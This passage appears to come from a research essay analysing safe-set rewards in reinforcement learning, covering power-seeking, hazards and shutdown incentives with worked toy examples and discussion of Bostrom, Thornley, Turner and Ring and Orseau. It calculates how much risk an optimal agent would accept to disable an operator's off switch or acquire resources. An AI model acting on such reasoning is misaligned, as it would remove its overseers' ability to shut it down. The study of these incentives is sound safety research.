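- On the second, it can earn a bonus of α ln 2 at every step after the fork. From the fork, these bonuses are worth α ln 2 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 9α ln 2.
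- The optimal policy takes each action with probability proportional to e^(q/α), where q is the discounted total after that action, including bonuses. The values of q differ by 9α ln 2, so the odds in favour of the second branch are e^(9 ln 2) = 2⁹, or 512 to 1.

The temperature cancels out. The safe-set reward gives the agent no reason to go the other way, however small the bonus is. In general, the odds are 2 to the power γ/(1 − γ), which is 2 to 1 at γ = 0.5 and more than 10²⁹ to 1 at γ = 0.99.

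In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) studied this bonus in systems with both a task and a constraint. They proved that, as the temperature rises, the optimal policy approaches the safe policy with the highest entropy. If the only reward is for staying in the safe set, that policy is optimal at any positive temperature, because all safe policies earn the same reward.

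Their first experiment uses a grid with a cliff in the middle of the bottom row. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner, loses 1 for each action until it reaches the right-hand column, and has a discount factor of 0.95. A fence removes the actions that would lead over the cliff, so squares next to the cliff have three actions instead of four. This lowers the maximum entropy there from 1.39 to 1.10. As the temperature rose, the agent's most likely route moved further from the cliff and took longer. When the agent maximised only entropy, its most likely route from the left side led to the top-left corner instead of the target.

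The fence enforces the constraint exactly, but a designer usually can't do that without knowing the kernel. If the designer uses a penalty instead, the agent gives every action some probability, including the unviable ones. Massiani and colleagues showed that a large enough penalty makes the probabilities of unviable actions as small as desired, and that above a finite threshold the agent's most likely action is always safe. The penalty has to grow with the temperature, because any fixed penalty is too small at a high enough temperature.

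They then tested whether the bonus protects against disturbances in two standard simulations. One is a pendulum that must not tilt more than 90 degrees. Its reward increases as it nears a 40-degree tilt, which its motor is too weak to hold. The other is a one-legged hopping robot that must stay upright. They trained agents without noise, using 25 random seeds for each temperature. In testing, each agent always took its most likely action, and the researchers added random noise to that action. The table shows the average share of 100 test episodes without a failure. The strongest noise shown for each system is as large as the largest action the agent could take.

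| Temperature | Pendulum, noise up to 1 | Pendulum, noise up to 2 | Hopper, noise up to 0.5 | Hopper, noise up to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 42% | 54% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 66% | 95% | 34% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 61% | 83% | 48% |

Higher temperatures generally made the agents much more robust, though not with every increase, and the hopper's results varied widely between seeds. The agents also performed their tasks less well, with the pendulum staying closer to upright and the hopper moving more slowly. At high temperatures, some hoppers learned to stand still and collect only the reward for staying upright, which is in effect a safe-set reward. Massiani and colleagues call standing still arguably the most robust behaviour. They found the link between entropy and robustness by experiment and leave a formal account to future work.

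This bias resembles power-seeking, since it favours states from which the agent has many ways to continue. It led the hopper to do very little, but it leads the agent with the generator to acquire resources. With one depot and at least two units of fuel, the agent's viable actions are refilling, waiting and buying. With two depots, it can also sell one. An agent with more depots can do everything an agent with fewer can, and it can still sell one when the other agent is down to its last. The bonus therefore makes buying more likely than waiting, even though the second depot adds nothing to the safe-set reward.

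Whether an entropy bonus discourages shutdown depends on how many actions the off state has and whether the agent still earns the bonus there. The off state in the robot's map has one action. In Turner and colleagues' definition, a terminal state has the same actions as any other, and all of them leave the agent where it is. Massiani and colleagues treat the target squares in the cliff experiment the same way, so their agent continues to earn the full bonus there. The bonus counts actions separately even when they lead to the same future. If the off state has four such actions, all four are viable, and in a fork between off and a running state with two viable actions, the odds are (4/2)⁹, or 512 to 1, in favour of off. If the bonus stops when the agent is off, the odds are 512 to 1 in favour of the running state.

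Heim and colleagues' safety measure counts viable actions directly. Massiani and colleagues point out another weakness of rewarding an agent for this count, which is that the agent gets credit for an action even if it leads to a state with few options. An entropy bonus gives credit only for actions that the agent's own policy might take, so the agent has to accept the states they lead to.

### Changing as little as possible

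Aubin (1993), in *Anti-Pollution Tax Policy*, argues that several actions often keep a system viable, so viability theory needs a further rule to choose between them. He proposes the inertia principle, which keeps the controls constant as long as viability is not at risk. He developed it for economies, species and societies, where no single decision-maker steers the whole system. In his example, a tax slows the growth of a polluting industry whose output must meet demand without exceeding a pollution limit. The tax stays the same until output is about to exceed the limit, and then it has to change.

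*Dynamic Regulation of Controlled Systems, Inertia Principle and Heavy Viable Solutions* (Aubin and Frankowska, 1989) gives a mathematical version of the heavy controller described earlier, called heavy evolutions. The control stays constant until keeping it would take the system out of K. A crisis then begins, during which the control changes as slowly as viability allows until a new constant value can keep the system in K.

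If controls can't change instantly, they have to start changing before the state reaches the boundary. Aubin and Frankowska consider a scarce good whose consumption x must stay between 0 and b. Consumption follows x′ = ax − u, where u is the price, and the price can rise by at most c per unit of time. If the price starts at 0, it must begin to rise by the time consumption reaches (c/a²)(1 − e^(−a²b/c)). This threshold is lower when the price can only rise more slowly. With a = b = 1, it is 0.63 if c = 1 and 0.43 if c = 0.5.

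Heavy evolutions can also become locked into one control. Aubin calls the set of states in which a constant control keeps the system viable forever the viability niche of that control. Once a heavy evolution enters the niche of its current control, the control never changes again. For example, suppose the agent with the generator has one depot, a full tank and "wait" as its current action. It waits four times, until it has one unit of fuel left, and then has to refill. Refilling keeps the tank full, so the agent never has to change its action again and keeps refilling forever.

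The inertia principle gives an agent no reason to gain power for its own sake or to give up power it already has, so its behaviour depends on where the system starts. If the agent's initial action is "buy", it buys four more depots before its fuel runs low, and only then begins refilling. A robot that is staying in the hall remains there and never switches itself off. But if its operators switch it off and the off state is in K, this doesn't threaten viability, so the principle gives the robot no reason to change its behaviour to stop them.

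Not every rule from viability theory decides between equally safe actions. *A viability approach to the coupling of climate and economic systems* (2010) describes both heavy and persistent evolutions. Persistent evolutions maximise the time before the system leaves its environment. In the viability kernel, this time is infinite for every viable policy, so maximising it does not favour any of them.

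### A small cost on acting

A designer can also discourage unnecessary activity by subtracting a small penalty c from the reward for each action other than waiting. This resembles inertia but produces different behaviour. With one depot and a full tank, the agent again waits four times and then refills, but afterwards it goes back to waiting because each refill is penalised. At γ = 0.9, it refills at steps 4, 9, 14 and so on, for a total discounted penalty of c × 0.9⁴/(1 − 0.9⁵) ≈ 1.60c. An agent that refilled at every step from the start would incur 10c.

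The cost gives the agent a strict reason not to buy a second depot, however small c is, because a second depot adds no reward. It doesn't stop the agent from using the depot it needs, unless c is too large. With one unit of fuel left, never refilling is worth 1, and refilling every fifth step is worth 10 − c/(1 − 0.9⁵) ≈ 10 − 2.44c. Refilling is better as long as c is below about 3.69. Costs can cause a similar problem when the main reward is for a task. In one of the satellite examples in Massiani and colleagues' *Safe Value Functions*, the controller was penalized for thrust and high speed, and the optimal policies needed a failure penalty of 136 to be safe everywhere.

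Whether the delivery robot avoids shutdown depends on what the designer penalizes. Suppose the off state is in K, and the robot loses 0.01 reward for every move but nothing for staying put. Staying in the hall is worth 10 and switching off is worth 9.99, so it stays. If it instead loses 0.01 for electricity at every step while it is running, staying is worth 9.9 and switching off at once is worth 9.99, so it switches off. If the only penalty is 0.01 for blocking operators who are about to switch it off, it lets them.

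A penalty for acting also leads the agent to keep a smaller safety margin. The agent with the generator reduces its penalty by about 0.52c, or 0.005 if c is 0.01, by refilling when one unit of fuel is left instead of two. If one unit leaked when the tank was at its lowest, the generator would stop for good.

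## When do random or hostile disturbances make power worth having?

The hazard h is the probability per step that something, such as a leak that stops the generator for good, permanently forces the system out of K. If h is above zero whatever the agent does, no policy is certain to keep the system in K, so the viability kernel is empty. The tie between viable policies then disappears, and the agent gains from any kind of power that lowers h.

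### How much risk a lower hazard is worth

Suppose the hazard is the same at every step. The agent earns 1 now. With probability 1 − h it is still in K at the next step and faces the same situation again, and with probability h it earns nothing more. Its discounted total V therefore satisfies V = 1 + γ(1 − h)V, which gives

V = 1/(1 − γ(1 − h)).

Without a hazard, this is the usual 1/(1 − γ). A hazard has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1 − h). Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, treat the discount factor as the probability that an episode continues, so on their reading γ and γ(1 − h) are both probabilities of getting another step.

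A hazard h makes power worth having only if the agent can change h. If h is the same whatever the agent does inside K, all policies that never leave K voluntarily still have the same expected return.

Suppose the agent faces a hazard of 1% per step, but can take one risky step, such as moving to a better protected site, that cuts the hazard to 0.1% from then on. The risky step causes immediate failure with probability p, which replaces the usual 1% for that step. Moving is worth 1 + γ(1 − p)V(0.1%) and staying is worth 1 + γ × 0.99 × V(1%), so the agent moves if p is below 1 − 0.99 × V(1%)/V(0.1%).

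| Discount factor | Total at h = 1% | Total at h = 0.1% | Largest risk accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 50.25 | 90.99 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 9.17 | 9.91 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 1.980 | 1.998 | 2% |

A patient agent whose only goal is to stay in K will therefore accept a nearly 50% chance of leaving K immediately. As γ approaches 1, V approaches 1/h, which is 100 steps at the higher hazard and 1,000 at the lower one. The largest risk the agent will accept to get the lower hazard then approaches 90%, because a 10% chance of 1,000 steps is worth about as much as 100 steps.

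An agent that maximises average reward is indifferent between a constant hazard of 1% and one of 0.1%. Permanent failure is eventually certain under any constant hazard above zero, so the long-run average reward is 0 in both cases.

Hazards also give the agent with the generator a reason to want a second depot. Suppose fuel now comes straight from the depots, with no tank, and each depot breaks down with probability 10% at each step, independently of the others. The generator powers the repairs, so as long as one depot still works, the agent can fix all the broken ones before the next step. If they all break down at once, the generator stops for good. With n depots, the hazard is 0.1ⁿ per step. The last column below subtracts 0.01 per depot for upkeep from the reward at each step while the generator runs. γ is 0.9.

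| Depots | Hazard | Total without upkeep | Total with upkeep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 5.26 | 5.21 |
| 2 | 1% | 9.17 | 8.99 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 9.91 | 9.61 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 9.99 | 9.59 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 9.999 | 9.50 |

Without upkeep, every extra depot is strictly better, although the gains after the third are tiny. With upkeep, the agent stops at three. It stops at four if upkeep is a tenth as large, and at five if it is a hundredth as large.

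### Reserves and the gambler's ruin

A reserve protects an agent slightly differently from a backup, by absorbing a run of bad luck. The standard model is the gambler's ruin. At each step the agent gains one unit with probability 55% or loses one with probability 45%, and it fails permanently when it has none left.

Let r be the probability that the agent ever falls one unit below its present level. This happens if it loses the next unit, with probability 0.45, or if it wins the next unit, with probability 0.55, and later falls by two. So r = 0.45 + 0.55r². The solutions are 1 and 0.45/0.55 ≈ 0.82, and r is the smaller one because the odds favour the agent. To go broke from n units, the agent must fall by one unit n times, so the probability of ruin is about 0.82ⁿ. Sigman (2009) reaches the same formula by calculating the chance of hitting a high target before ruin and then letting the target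 go to infinity.

| Units held | Probability of ruin | Reduction from one more unit | Discounted total at γ = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 13% | 2.4 percentage points | 93.6 |
| 20 | 1.8% | 0.33 percentage points | 99.6 |
| 50 | 0.004% | 0.0008 percentage points | 99.9999 |

Each extra unit of reserves reduces the risk of ruin, but only by 18% of whatever risk remains, so even a small penalty per unit is enough to stop the agent from accumulating more. Suppose that never being ruined is worth 1, being ruined is worth 0, and each unit subtracts 0.001. The agent then stops at 26 units. If each unit subtracts only 0.000001, it stops at 61.

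Better odds can protect an agent from ruin more than a larger reserve does. If an agent with 10 units raises its chance of winning from 55% to 60%, its probability of ruin falls to 1.7%, about the same as if it had doubled its reserve. If its chance of winning is 50% or lower, ruin is certain, and a larger reserve only delays it.

### Bostrom's argument about limited goals

Bostrom (2012) made a similar argument about agents with modest goals in *The Superintelligent Will*. He imagined an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using more resources to check that it had succeeded. Each check adds less expected value than the one before, but the agent continues as long as no other action has a higher expected value. He made the same point about an agent that cares only about a small region of space, whose goal is closer to a safe-set reward. That agent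 could still use resources from far away to build ever stronger defences around the region.

In a passage from his later book, *Superintelligence* (2014), quoted by the think tank IEET, Bostrom argues that a sensible agent never assigns exactly zero probability to having failed, because its evidence about the world is always uncertain. An agent told to make a million paperclips would therefore keep making them after reaching that number, in case it had miscounted.

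An agent with a safe-set reward can be unsure about both the past, like the paperclip agent, and the future, like the agent in the gambler's ruin. For example, a heating controller with a faulty thermometer might not know whether the room is in range now. A second thermometer is worth having only if its reading could change what the controller does. Bostrom notes that, in standard models, information that will never affect a decision has no value.

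The arithmetic supports Bostrom's claim that a limited goal doesn't put a natural limit on acquisition, but this depends heavily on his condition that acquisition has no relevant downside for the agent. With a pure safe-set reward, spending money, using electricity and causing other people losses don't lower the agent's reward unless they affect its time in K. The benefit of acquisition is limited, though, which matters if the designer adds any real penalty for it. At γ = 0.9, an agent with three depots already gets 9.91 of a possible 10, so all further protection combined is worth less than 0.09.

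Bostrom expects costs to fall too. Once an agent can build a probe that copies itself, it can settle much of the universe with one launch, so he thinks it might keep building safeguards indefinitely even if returns decline steeply. He also considers an agent that discounts the future. Later resources are worth less to it today, but the cost of sending later probes shrinks by the same factor, so discounting alone never makes it stop. With a safe-set reward, falling costs may not be enough to keep the agent building, because the benefit also shrinks as the remaining hazard does. In the depot example, building would continue only if each new depot cost about a tenth as much as the previous one.

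Bostrom accepts that acquisition may not be worthwhile for agents that lack cheap technology or compete with others of similar power. *Superintelligence 12*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, adds that infrastructure is less valuable to agents with short time horizons or goals that take few resources to fulfil. The hazard formula supports the point about time horizons. With a short horizon of γ = 0.5, cutting the hazard from 1% to 0.1% adds only 0.018 to the agent's total.

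### Leaving K on purpose

So far, leaving K has always been permanent. If the agent can come back, it may leave deliberately to reduce a hazard.

Suppose the heating controller's boiler has a 1% chance per step of cracking, which would leave the room cold forever. The controller can replace it with one that never fails, but the room will be too cold for m steps during the work. We assume nothing else can go wrong in that time. With γ = 0.99, keeping the old boiler is worth 50.25. Replacing it gives a reward of 1 for the present step, 0 for each of the next m steps, and 1 per step after that, for a total value of 1 + 100 × 0.99^(m+1). This is 50.48 for m = 69 and 49.99 for m = 70. An optimal controller therefore leaves the room cold for up to 69 steps to eliminate a 1% chance per step of permanent failure.

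The more weight the agent gives to the future, the longer it will break the constraint now. It would accept no cold steps at γ = 0.9, but about 2,400 at γ = 0.999.

The incentive is much weaker if accidents are also temporary. Suppose a cracked boiler leaves the room cold for only ten steps and then works again. With γ = 0.99, keeping that boiler is worth 91.35, and the controller will accept at most nine cold steps to replace it.

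This is consistent with the earlier result that an optimal agent in the viability kernel never leaves K. The controller is outside the kernel because the old boiler can crack at any time.

Changing the reward for each step outside K from 0 to −1,000 does not prevent deliberate violations. It multiplies every total by 1,001 and then subtracts the same constant, so the ranking of policies stays the same. A large enough one-off penalty for the first exit does prevent deliberate violations, because leaving on purpose incurs it at once, while an accident may come much later or never. In the boiler example with γ = 0.99, a first-exit penalty above 99 rules out even a single cold step.

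Another solution is to end the episode when the agent leaves K, so that it can't earn anything by coming back. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) does this to train a safety filter, a program that replaces a controller's unsafe actions with safe ones. The filter earns 1 for each step in a safe set. When it leaves the set, it receives −1/(1 − γ) and the episode ends. If it fails at step T, its total is (1 − 2γᵀ)/(1 − γ). This reward favours the policies with the lowest expected value of γᵀ, as a safe-set reward does when failure is permanent. In simulations of a cart with a pole and a walking robot, the method reduced failures during training at least a hundredfold compared with established methods.

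### The goal of never leaving

An agent that maximises the probability of never leaving K won't choose to leave K briefly to make its future safer, as long as it has some chance of never leaving. But this goal can require much more power than the discounted goal does.

If h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on are the hazards at successive steps, the probability of never leaving is (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)…. If no hazard is 1, this product is positive exactly when the hazards have a finite sum. The logarithm of the product is the sum of the terms ln(1 − h). Each term is at most −h, so an infinite sum of hazards makes the product zero. When h is small, ln(1 − h) is also close to −h, so a finite sum keeps the product positive.

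| Hazards | Sum | Probability of never leaving K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% at every step | infinite | 0 |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | infinite | 0 |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … | 0.64 | 1/2 |
| 1%, 0.5%, 0.25%, … | 0.02 | 98% |

The second row shows that hazards can fall towards zero and still be certain to catch the agent eventually.

If the agent in the depot example starts with one depot and adds another at every step, its hazards are 10%, 1%, 0.1% and so on, and it has an 89% chance of never failing. If it ever stops adding depots, that chance is 0, however many it has. The seemingly cautious goal of never failing therefore requires endless growth, whereas the discounted agent with a small upkeep cost stopped at three depots.

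Endless growth requires infinitely many states, though. In a finite process with an empty viability kernel, every policy has zero probability of staying in K forever. The procedure for computing the kernel deletes a state when every action there has some chance of leading out of K or to a state deleted in an earlier round, and here it deletes every state in K. If K has k states and the smallest nonzero transition probability is ε, the agent leaves K within any k steps with probability at least εᵏ, whatever it does. Its chance of remaining in K therefore goes to zero as the number of steps grows.

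So if the depot agent has room for only ten depots, "never leave K" gives it no reason to build any, but ten are still better than nine under a discounted safe-set reward. If the kernel isn't empty, an agent that starts outside the kernel maximises its probability of reaching it before leaving K.

Eisele and colleagues avoid the problem by redefining a viable state as one from which some policy has a probability of at least 1 − δ of staying safe for T steps. Their noise has no upper limit, so they can't make claims about an infinite future. With T = 100 and δ = 10%, the agent needs at least a 90% chance of surviving 100 steps. Its chance is 37% with two depots and 90.5% with three, so two aren't enough but three are.

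An agent whose only goal is to pass this test gains nothing from a fourth depot. But the test doesn't penalise extra depots either, so the agent is indifferent between three and three thousand. According to IEET's discussion, Bostrom had a related doubt about probability thresholds. An agent that needs to be only 95% sure of success might still reach that level in a way no human would expect.

### Worst-case disturbances

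Engineers often don't know the probability of a disturbance, or face an opponent who picks the worst moment, so they may want a guarantee against every disturbance up to some limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Reach-Avoid-Stay Problems* (Chenevert, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines the robust viability kernel as the states from which some control policy keeps the system in the required set against every allowed disturbance policy. For example, a vehicle that enters its target area too fast to stop there is in the target set but outside the robust kernel.

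On a finite map, we can use the same deletion procedure as before with a stricter test. A state stays on the list only if it has an action for which every allowed disturbance leads to a state still on the list. We already apply this test to random moves when computing the ordinary kernel, so we delete a state if each of its actions could lead off the list, however small the chance, just as we would if the disturbance were hostile.

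It also matters whether the disturbance observes the controller's action before responding, as it does in Rao and colleagues' model. Suppose the agent stores its fuel in one of two sheds at each step and a saboteur can burn one shed. If the saboteur sees where the fuel went, the agent fails at once. If not, the agent can choose at random and survive each step with probability 1/2. Hiding its choice therefore helps an agent that maximises discounted reward, but the agent is outside the robust kernel in both cases.

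An agent facing a bounded opponent needs a specific amount of power. Suppose a saboteur can break up to two depots per step, and the agent can repair them if at least one still works. The agent needs three depots to be inside the robust kernel, and a fourth adds nothing to the guarantee. If breakdowns are random instead, every extra depot is slightly useful.

Chenevert and colleagues wanted a vehicle to reach the robust kernel and then stay there. Their value function tied all states in the kernel at zero, so it gave the vehicle no incentive to arrive promptly. They replaced it with a function that is positive inside the kernel and used a separate policy for staying there.

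Against some opponents, no number of depots helps. Suppose another party has a lever that disconnects all the depots at once and permanently stops the generator. Every state in which this party can still use the lever is outside the robust kernel. If the agent can disable the lever, the kernel can contain only states in which it has already done so or can do so before the other party has time to act. If the lever has not yet been disabled, every policy that guarantees staying in K disables it and so removes the other party's influence. If the agent cannot disable the lever, the kernel is empty and no policy can guarantee staying in K.

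The result holds whether or not the other party wants to pull the lever. A friendly operator who would use it once in a million steps counts the same as an enemy. An off switch is such a lever if being off counts as outside K. An agent with discounted reward, however, does take the probability into account. For a step that completely removes a constant hazard, the formula at the start of the section gives h × V as the largest immediate risk the agent accepts. With γ = 0.99 and a one-in-a-million hazard, that is about 1 in 10,000. The agent would therefore still disable the lever if doing so carried no risk or penalty, but a small one would be enough to deter it.

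Turner and colleagues conjecture that, when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. Thorstad objects that they offer no extended argument for this. For a safe-set reward, the conjecture holds only if other agents create a hazard or hold resources that would reduce one. Taking their resources must also lower the total hazard by enough to outweigh the risk and any other drawback of taking them.

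### Refuges and the dangers of acquiring power

Sometimes the best response to a hazard is to give up power. Suppose the agent with the depots can connect its generator to a fuel pipeline that never fails, but must hand over all its depots in exchange. With γ = 0.9, its future is worth 10, the maximum, if it connects, and 9.99 if it keeps four depots. The agent strictly prefers the pipeline to any number of depots. Once connected, it faces no hazard and the ties return, so it has no reason to get its depots back.

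A refuge like this may leave the agent with only one available action. The refuge then has low POWER under uniform random rewards, yet the agent prefers it to every more flexible but riskier position. An off state that counts as safe can also be such a refuge.

If the way to the refuge is risky, the agent again accepts an immediate risk of up to h × V. With γ = 0.9, this limit is 53% for an agent with one depot, about 1% with three and 0.01% with five. An agent that is already well protected may therefore stay where it is.

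Acquiring power can also create new hazards. Suppose rivals see each depot after the first as a threat, and each adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance that they destroy the generator. The total hazard is then 10% with one depot, 1.1% with two, 0.3% with three and 0.31% with four. The agent stops at three, even though its reward includes no penalty for building more, because a fourth would add more danger than it removed.

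Bostrom similarly writes that other powerful agents complicate the case for acquiring resources in ways that nobody yet fully understands. He also writes that even an agent with no rivals might avoid developing technologies that could threaten its own internal stability.

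## Does it matter whether being switched off counts as safe?

An optimal agent may avoid shutdown, be indifferent to it or seek it, depending on whether the off state belongs to the safe set K and whether the agent faces a hazard while it is on. These two conditions give four cases.

### The four cases

Suppose an agent is running and in K, with γ = 0.99. It can stay on, or switch itself off for good from the next step without risk. If there is a hazard, it is 1% per step and affects the agent only while it is on.

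| Off state | Hazard while on | Total if it stays on | Total if it switches off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not in K | none | 100 | 1 |
| Not in K | 1% | 50.25 | 1 |
| In K | none | 100 | 100 |
| In K | 1% | 50.25 | 100 |

If off is not in K and there is no hazard, switching off is unviable, like any other action that leads out of the kernel. The agent has to stay on but gains nothing from further power. Suppose the delivery robot's constraint is "out of the pit and running". The kernel is then the dock and the hall, and four of the eight policies are optimal instead of six. With γ = 0.9, the robot in the hall earns 1 by switching off and 2.71 by sliding into the pit. Both end in permanent failure, but the slide takes longer, so a robot forced to choose between the two would choose the pit.

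If the off state is not in the safe set K and there is a hazard, the agent avoids shutdown and also gains from anything that makes other failures less likely.

If off is in K and there is no hazard, the agent is indifferent, and its tie-breaking rule decides.

If the off state is in K and there is any hazard, however small, shutdown is strictly best because the off state is a refuge like the fuel pipeline. The agent would take a route to its off switch that carried up to a 50% risk of immediate failure. It therefore has a reason to resist people who want to keep it running.

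Thornley (2024) proves a more general version of this split in *The shutdown problem*. He considers an agent that can try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed, try to get it pressed, or leave it alone. Under six conditions, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. One condition is that the agent doesn't care about the act of tampering itself. An agent with a safe-set reward meets this condition as long as tampering doesn't affect whether the system is in K.

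Thornley wants agents that neither resist shutdown nor seek it. Both incentives disappear only when the off state is in the safe set K and there is no hazard. The agent is then indifferent, because staying on and being switched off both earn the maximum reward. But even a small hazard in one option makes the agent strictly prefer the other.

### Average reward and the theorem about shutdown

Turner and colleagues conclude from Corollary 6.14 that agents maximising average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them, if they physically could. Below are the same four cases when only average reward counts.

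| Off state | Hazard while on | Average if it stays on | Average if it switches off | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not in K | none | 1 | 0 | stay on |
| Not in K | 1% | 0 | 0 | tie |
| In K | none | 1 | 1 | tie |
| In K | 1% | 0 | 1 | switch off |

So the agent strictly avoids shutdown in only one case. This is consistent with the corollary, which counts members of an orbit. The delivery robot's constraint, "out of the pit", has an orbit of six members. Avoiding the off state is strictly better in the one member that forbids it and ties in the other five. If the constraint is "out of the pit and running", two states are forbidden and the orbit has 15 members. Avoiding the off state is then strictly better in the five that forbid it and ties in the other ten. The corollary holds in both orbits because switching off is never strictly better, but avoiding it is strictly better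 in exactly those members that place the off state outside K.

Hazards weaken the corollary in another way. It concerns states in which the agent can remain with certainty, and an agent with a constant hazard can't remain in any running state. If every accident leads to the same failed state, the agent can end up only in that state or the off state. Swapping their rewards reverses which is better, so each is strictly better equally often. The corollary rules out a tendency to switch off only if there is a third state in which the agent can remain with certainty.

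### Operators with an off switch

If the off state is outside the safe set K, people who might switch the agent off are a hazard. Suppose operators have a 5% chance per step of switching it off permanently, and nothing else can take it out of K. At γ = 0.99, the hazard formula gives a total expected discounted reward of 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.95) = 16.81.

The agent can use one step to try to disable the switch, which removes the hazard for good if it succeeds. As before, the largest immediate risk of permanent failure it would accept for this is h × V, which here is 0.05 × 16.81 ≈ 0.84, or about 84%. This limit depends heavily on how much weight the agent gives to the future.

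| Discount factor | Total with the switch working | Total with no switch | Largest risk accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.90 | 2 | 9.5% |
| 0.9 | 6.90 | 10 | 34% |
| 0.99 | 16.81 | 100 | 84% |
| 0.999 | 19.63 | 1,000 | 98% |

Thornley found the same pattern in a setting that covers many other goals. His third theorem suggests that more patient agents will give up more early on to prevent or cause the shutdown button being pressed later. He calls this a worrying trade-off, because an agent has to be patient to be useful.

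The 84% figure assumes that shutdown is permanent. If the operators instead switch the agent back on after ten steps, its total with the switch working is 67.87. The largest risk it would accept then falls to about 32%, which is still a lot to risk to avoid temporary pauses.

It also assumes that the agent faces no other danger. If accidents add 1% per step, raising the total hazard to 6%, the agent would accept a risk of up to 73% to remove the switch but only 19% to remove the accidents. The agent treats both as ways of leaving K, and the switch is the more likely of the two.

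Counting the off state as safe, by including it in K, reverses this. Suppose the agent faces the 1% accident hazard and can't switch itself off. Its total reward is 50.25 without operators and 85.73 with operators who switch it off 5% of the time, because they will probably do so before an accident happens. The agent would want them to switch it off more often.

### An agent whose only goal is to survive

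A constraint can be about the agent itself or about the world. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) studied one that is purely about the agent. Their agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and can't be run on a real computer. The environment can read and rewrite the agent's code. Their "survival agent" has a utility of 1 at each step if its code matches the original, and 0 otherwise. It weights a fixed number of future steps equally and ignores later ones.

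This is a safe-set reward in which K is "my code is unchanged". Operators would take the agent out of K if they shut it down by deleting its code, or if they replaced it with a better program, even one with the same goal. K doesn't require the code to be running, so in principle an intact copy on a disk might count as safe. That can't happen in Ring and Orseau's model, where an external device always executes whatever code is there.

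Ring and Orseau expect the survival agent to explore when it can do so safely, since learning about the environment helps it avoid danger. But they argue that in some environments it will stop exploring. In their example, one action is harmless and the other deletes the agent's program for a single step before restoring it. Once the agent thinks this environment is likely enough, it never tries the second action again, so it would not find out if that action later became harmless.

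Their main result is that a reinforcement-learning agent can end up behaving in the same way. They give it a "delusion box", a device that lets it rewrite its own inputs, including its reward. The agent sets the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. In the special case they analyse, the environment can change the agent's program only by replacing it with a simple program that always takes the same action and receives no reward. The agent then gets 1 exactly when its code has not been replaced, whatever its designers wanted it to do.

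Ring and Orseau conclude that reinforcement-learning, goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents would all use the box and become "mere survival agents". They think a knowledge-seeking agent would not, because it must interact with the real environment to learn, and they suggest that it may be the best basis for general artificial intelligence. They offer most of this as argument rather than proof, and the equivalence with the survival agent applies to an agent that already knows its environment. Their result suggests how a safe-set reward could change from a constraint on the world into one about survival. If a heating controller is rewarded for its thermometer's reading and can make the thermometer read 20 degrees forever, it has only itself and the thermometer left to protect.

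### A constraint on the world

Most constraints that designers would write down don't mention the agent. If K is "the room is between 18 and 22 degrees", the reward depends on the room's temperature, not on whether the controller is on. After shutdown, the state may keep changing as the temperature does, but the agent has no choices. Shutdown is viable only if the room would stay in range without the agent.

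Suppose that each step without heating closes 10% of the gap between the room and the outdoors. The room is at 20 degrees.

- If it is 5 degrees outside, the room falls to 18.5 and then to 17.15, and it never recovers. At γ = 0.99, switching off is worth 1 + 0.99 = 1.99, compared with 100 for staying on.
- If it is 19 degrees outside, the room drifts towards 19 and never leaves the range. Switching off is worth 100, the same as staying on.

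The same controller with the same reward has a strong reason to avoid shutdown in winter and none in mild weather.

Some worlds don't need the agent. Suppose a robot looks after a sealed store of seeds, and K is "the seeds are dry". If the seal keeps moisture out indefinitely, the robot can switch off without affecting K. If the robot also has a 1% chance per step of damaging the seal as it moves around, the robot is the only hazard, and shutdown is strictly best.

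In practice, there may be some hazard whether the agent is on or off, and the better choice then depends on whether K is safer with the agent or without it. Suppose an unattended seal has a 1% chance per step of failing for good, which makes switching off worth 50.25. If the robot's repairs bring the overall hazard down to 0.2%, staying on is worth 83.47. If its clumsiness brings the overall hazard up to 2%, staying on is worth only 33.56.

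Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" therefore applies to the room in winter but not to the sealed store. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, points out that Russell expected self-preservation from "more or less" any definite objective, not every one.

An agent with this kind of goal can also favor its own replacement. Suppose the controller's operators want to install a new one that would reduce the hazard from 1% to 0.1%. The old controller would accept an immediate risk of up to 45% to bring about its replacement, the same as for a move to a better protected site, whereas Ring and Orseau's survival agent would resist.

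How quickly the world deteriorates after shutdown also matters. Suppose the operators still switch the controller off permanently with probability 5% per step, but the building's insulation keeps the room in range for 100 steps afterwards. The largest risk the controller would accept to disable the switch then falls from 84% to 31%.

A designer can include the agent's shutdown in such a constraint, but has to define it carefully. "In range, or the controller is off" counts every shutdown as safe, even if the pipes freeze. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) suggests counting only states in which the agent shuts down harmlessly as safe. For the heating controller, this would include being off in mild weather but not in winter. If a system learns its safe set from examples, the examples may not settle whether shutdown counts as safe, which a later section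 discusses.

### When people ask the agent to shut down

A request to shut down gives an agent evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic. An agent that takes this into account may decide that shutdown is better, even if it would otherwise have preferred to stay on. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that this undermines some formal arguments for expecting resistance. He thinks anyone who predicts resistance needs to show that the agent would be badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them.

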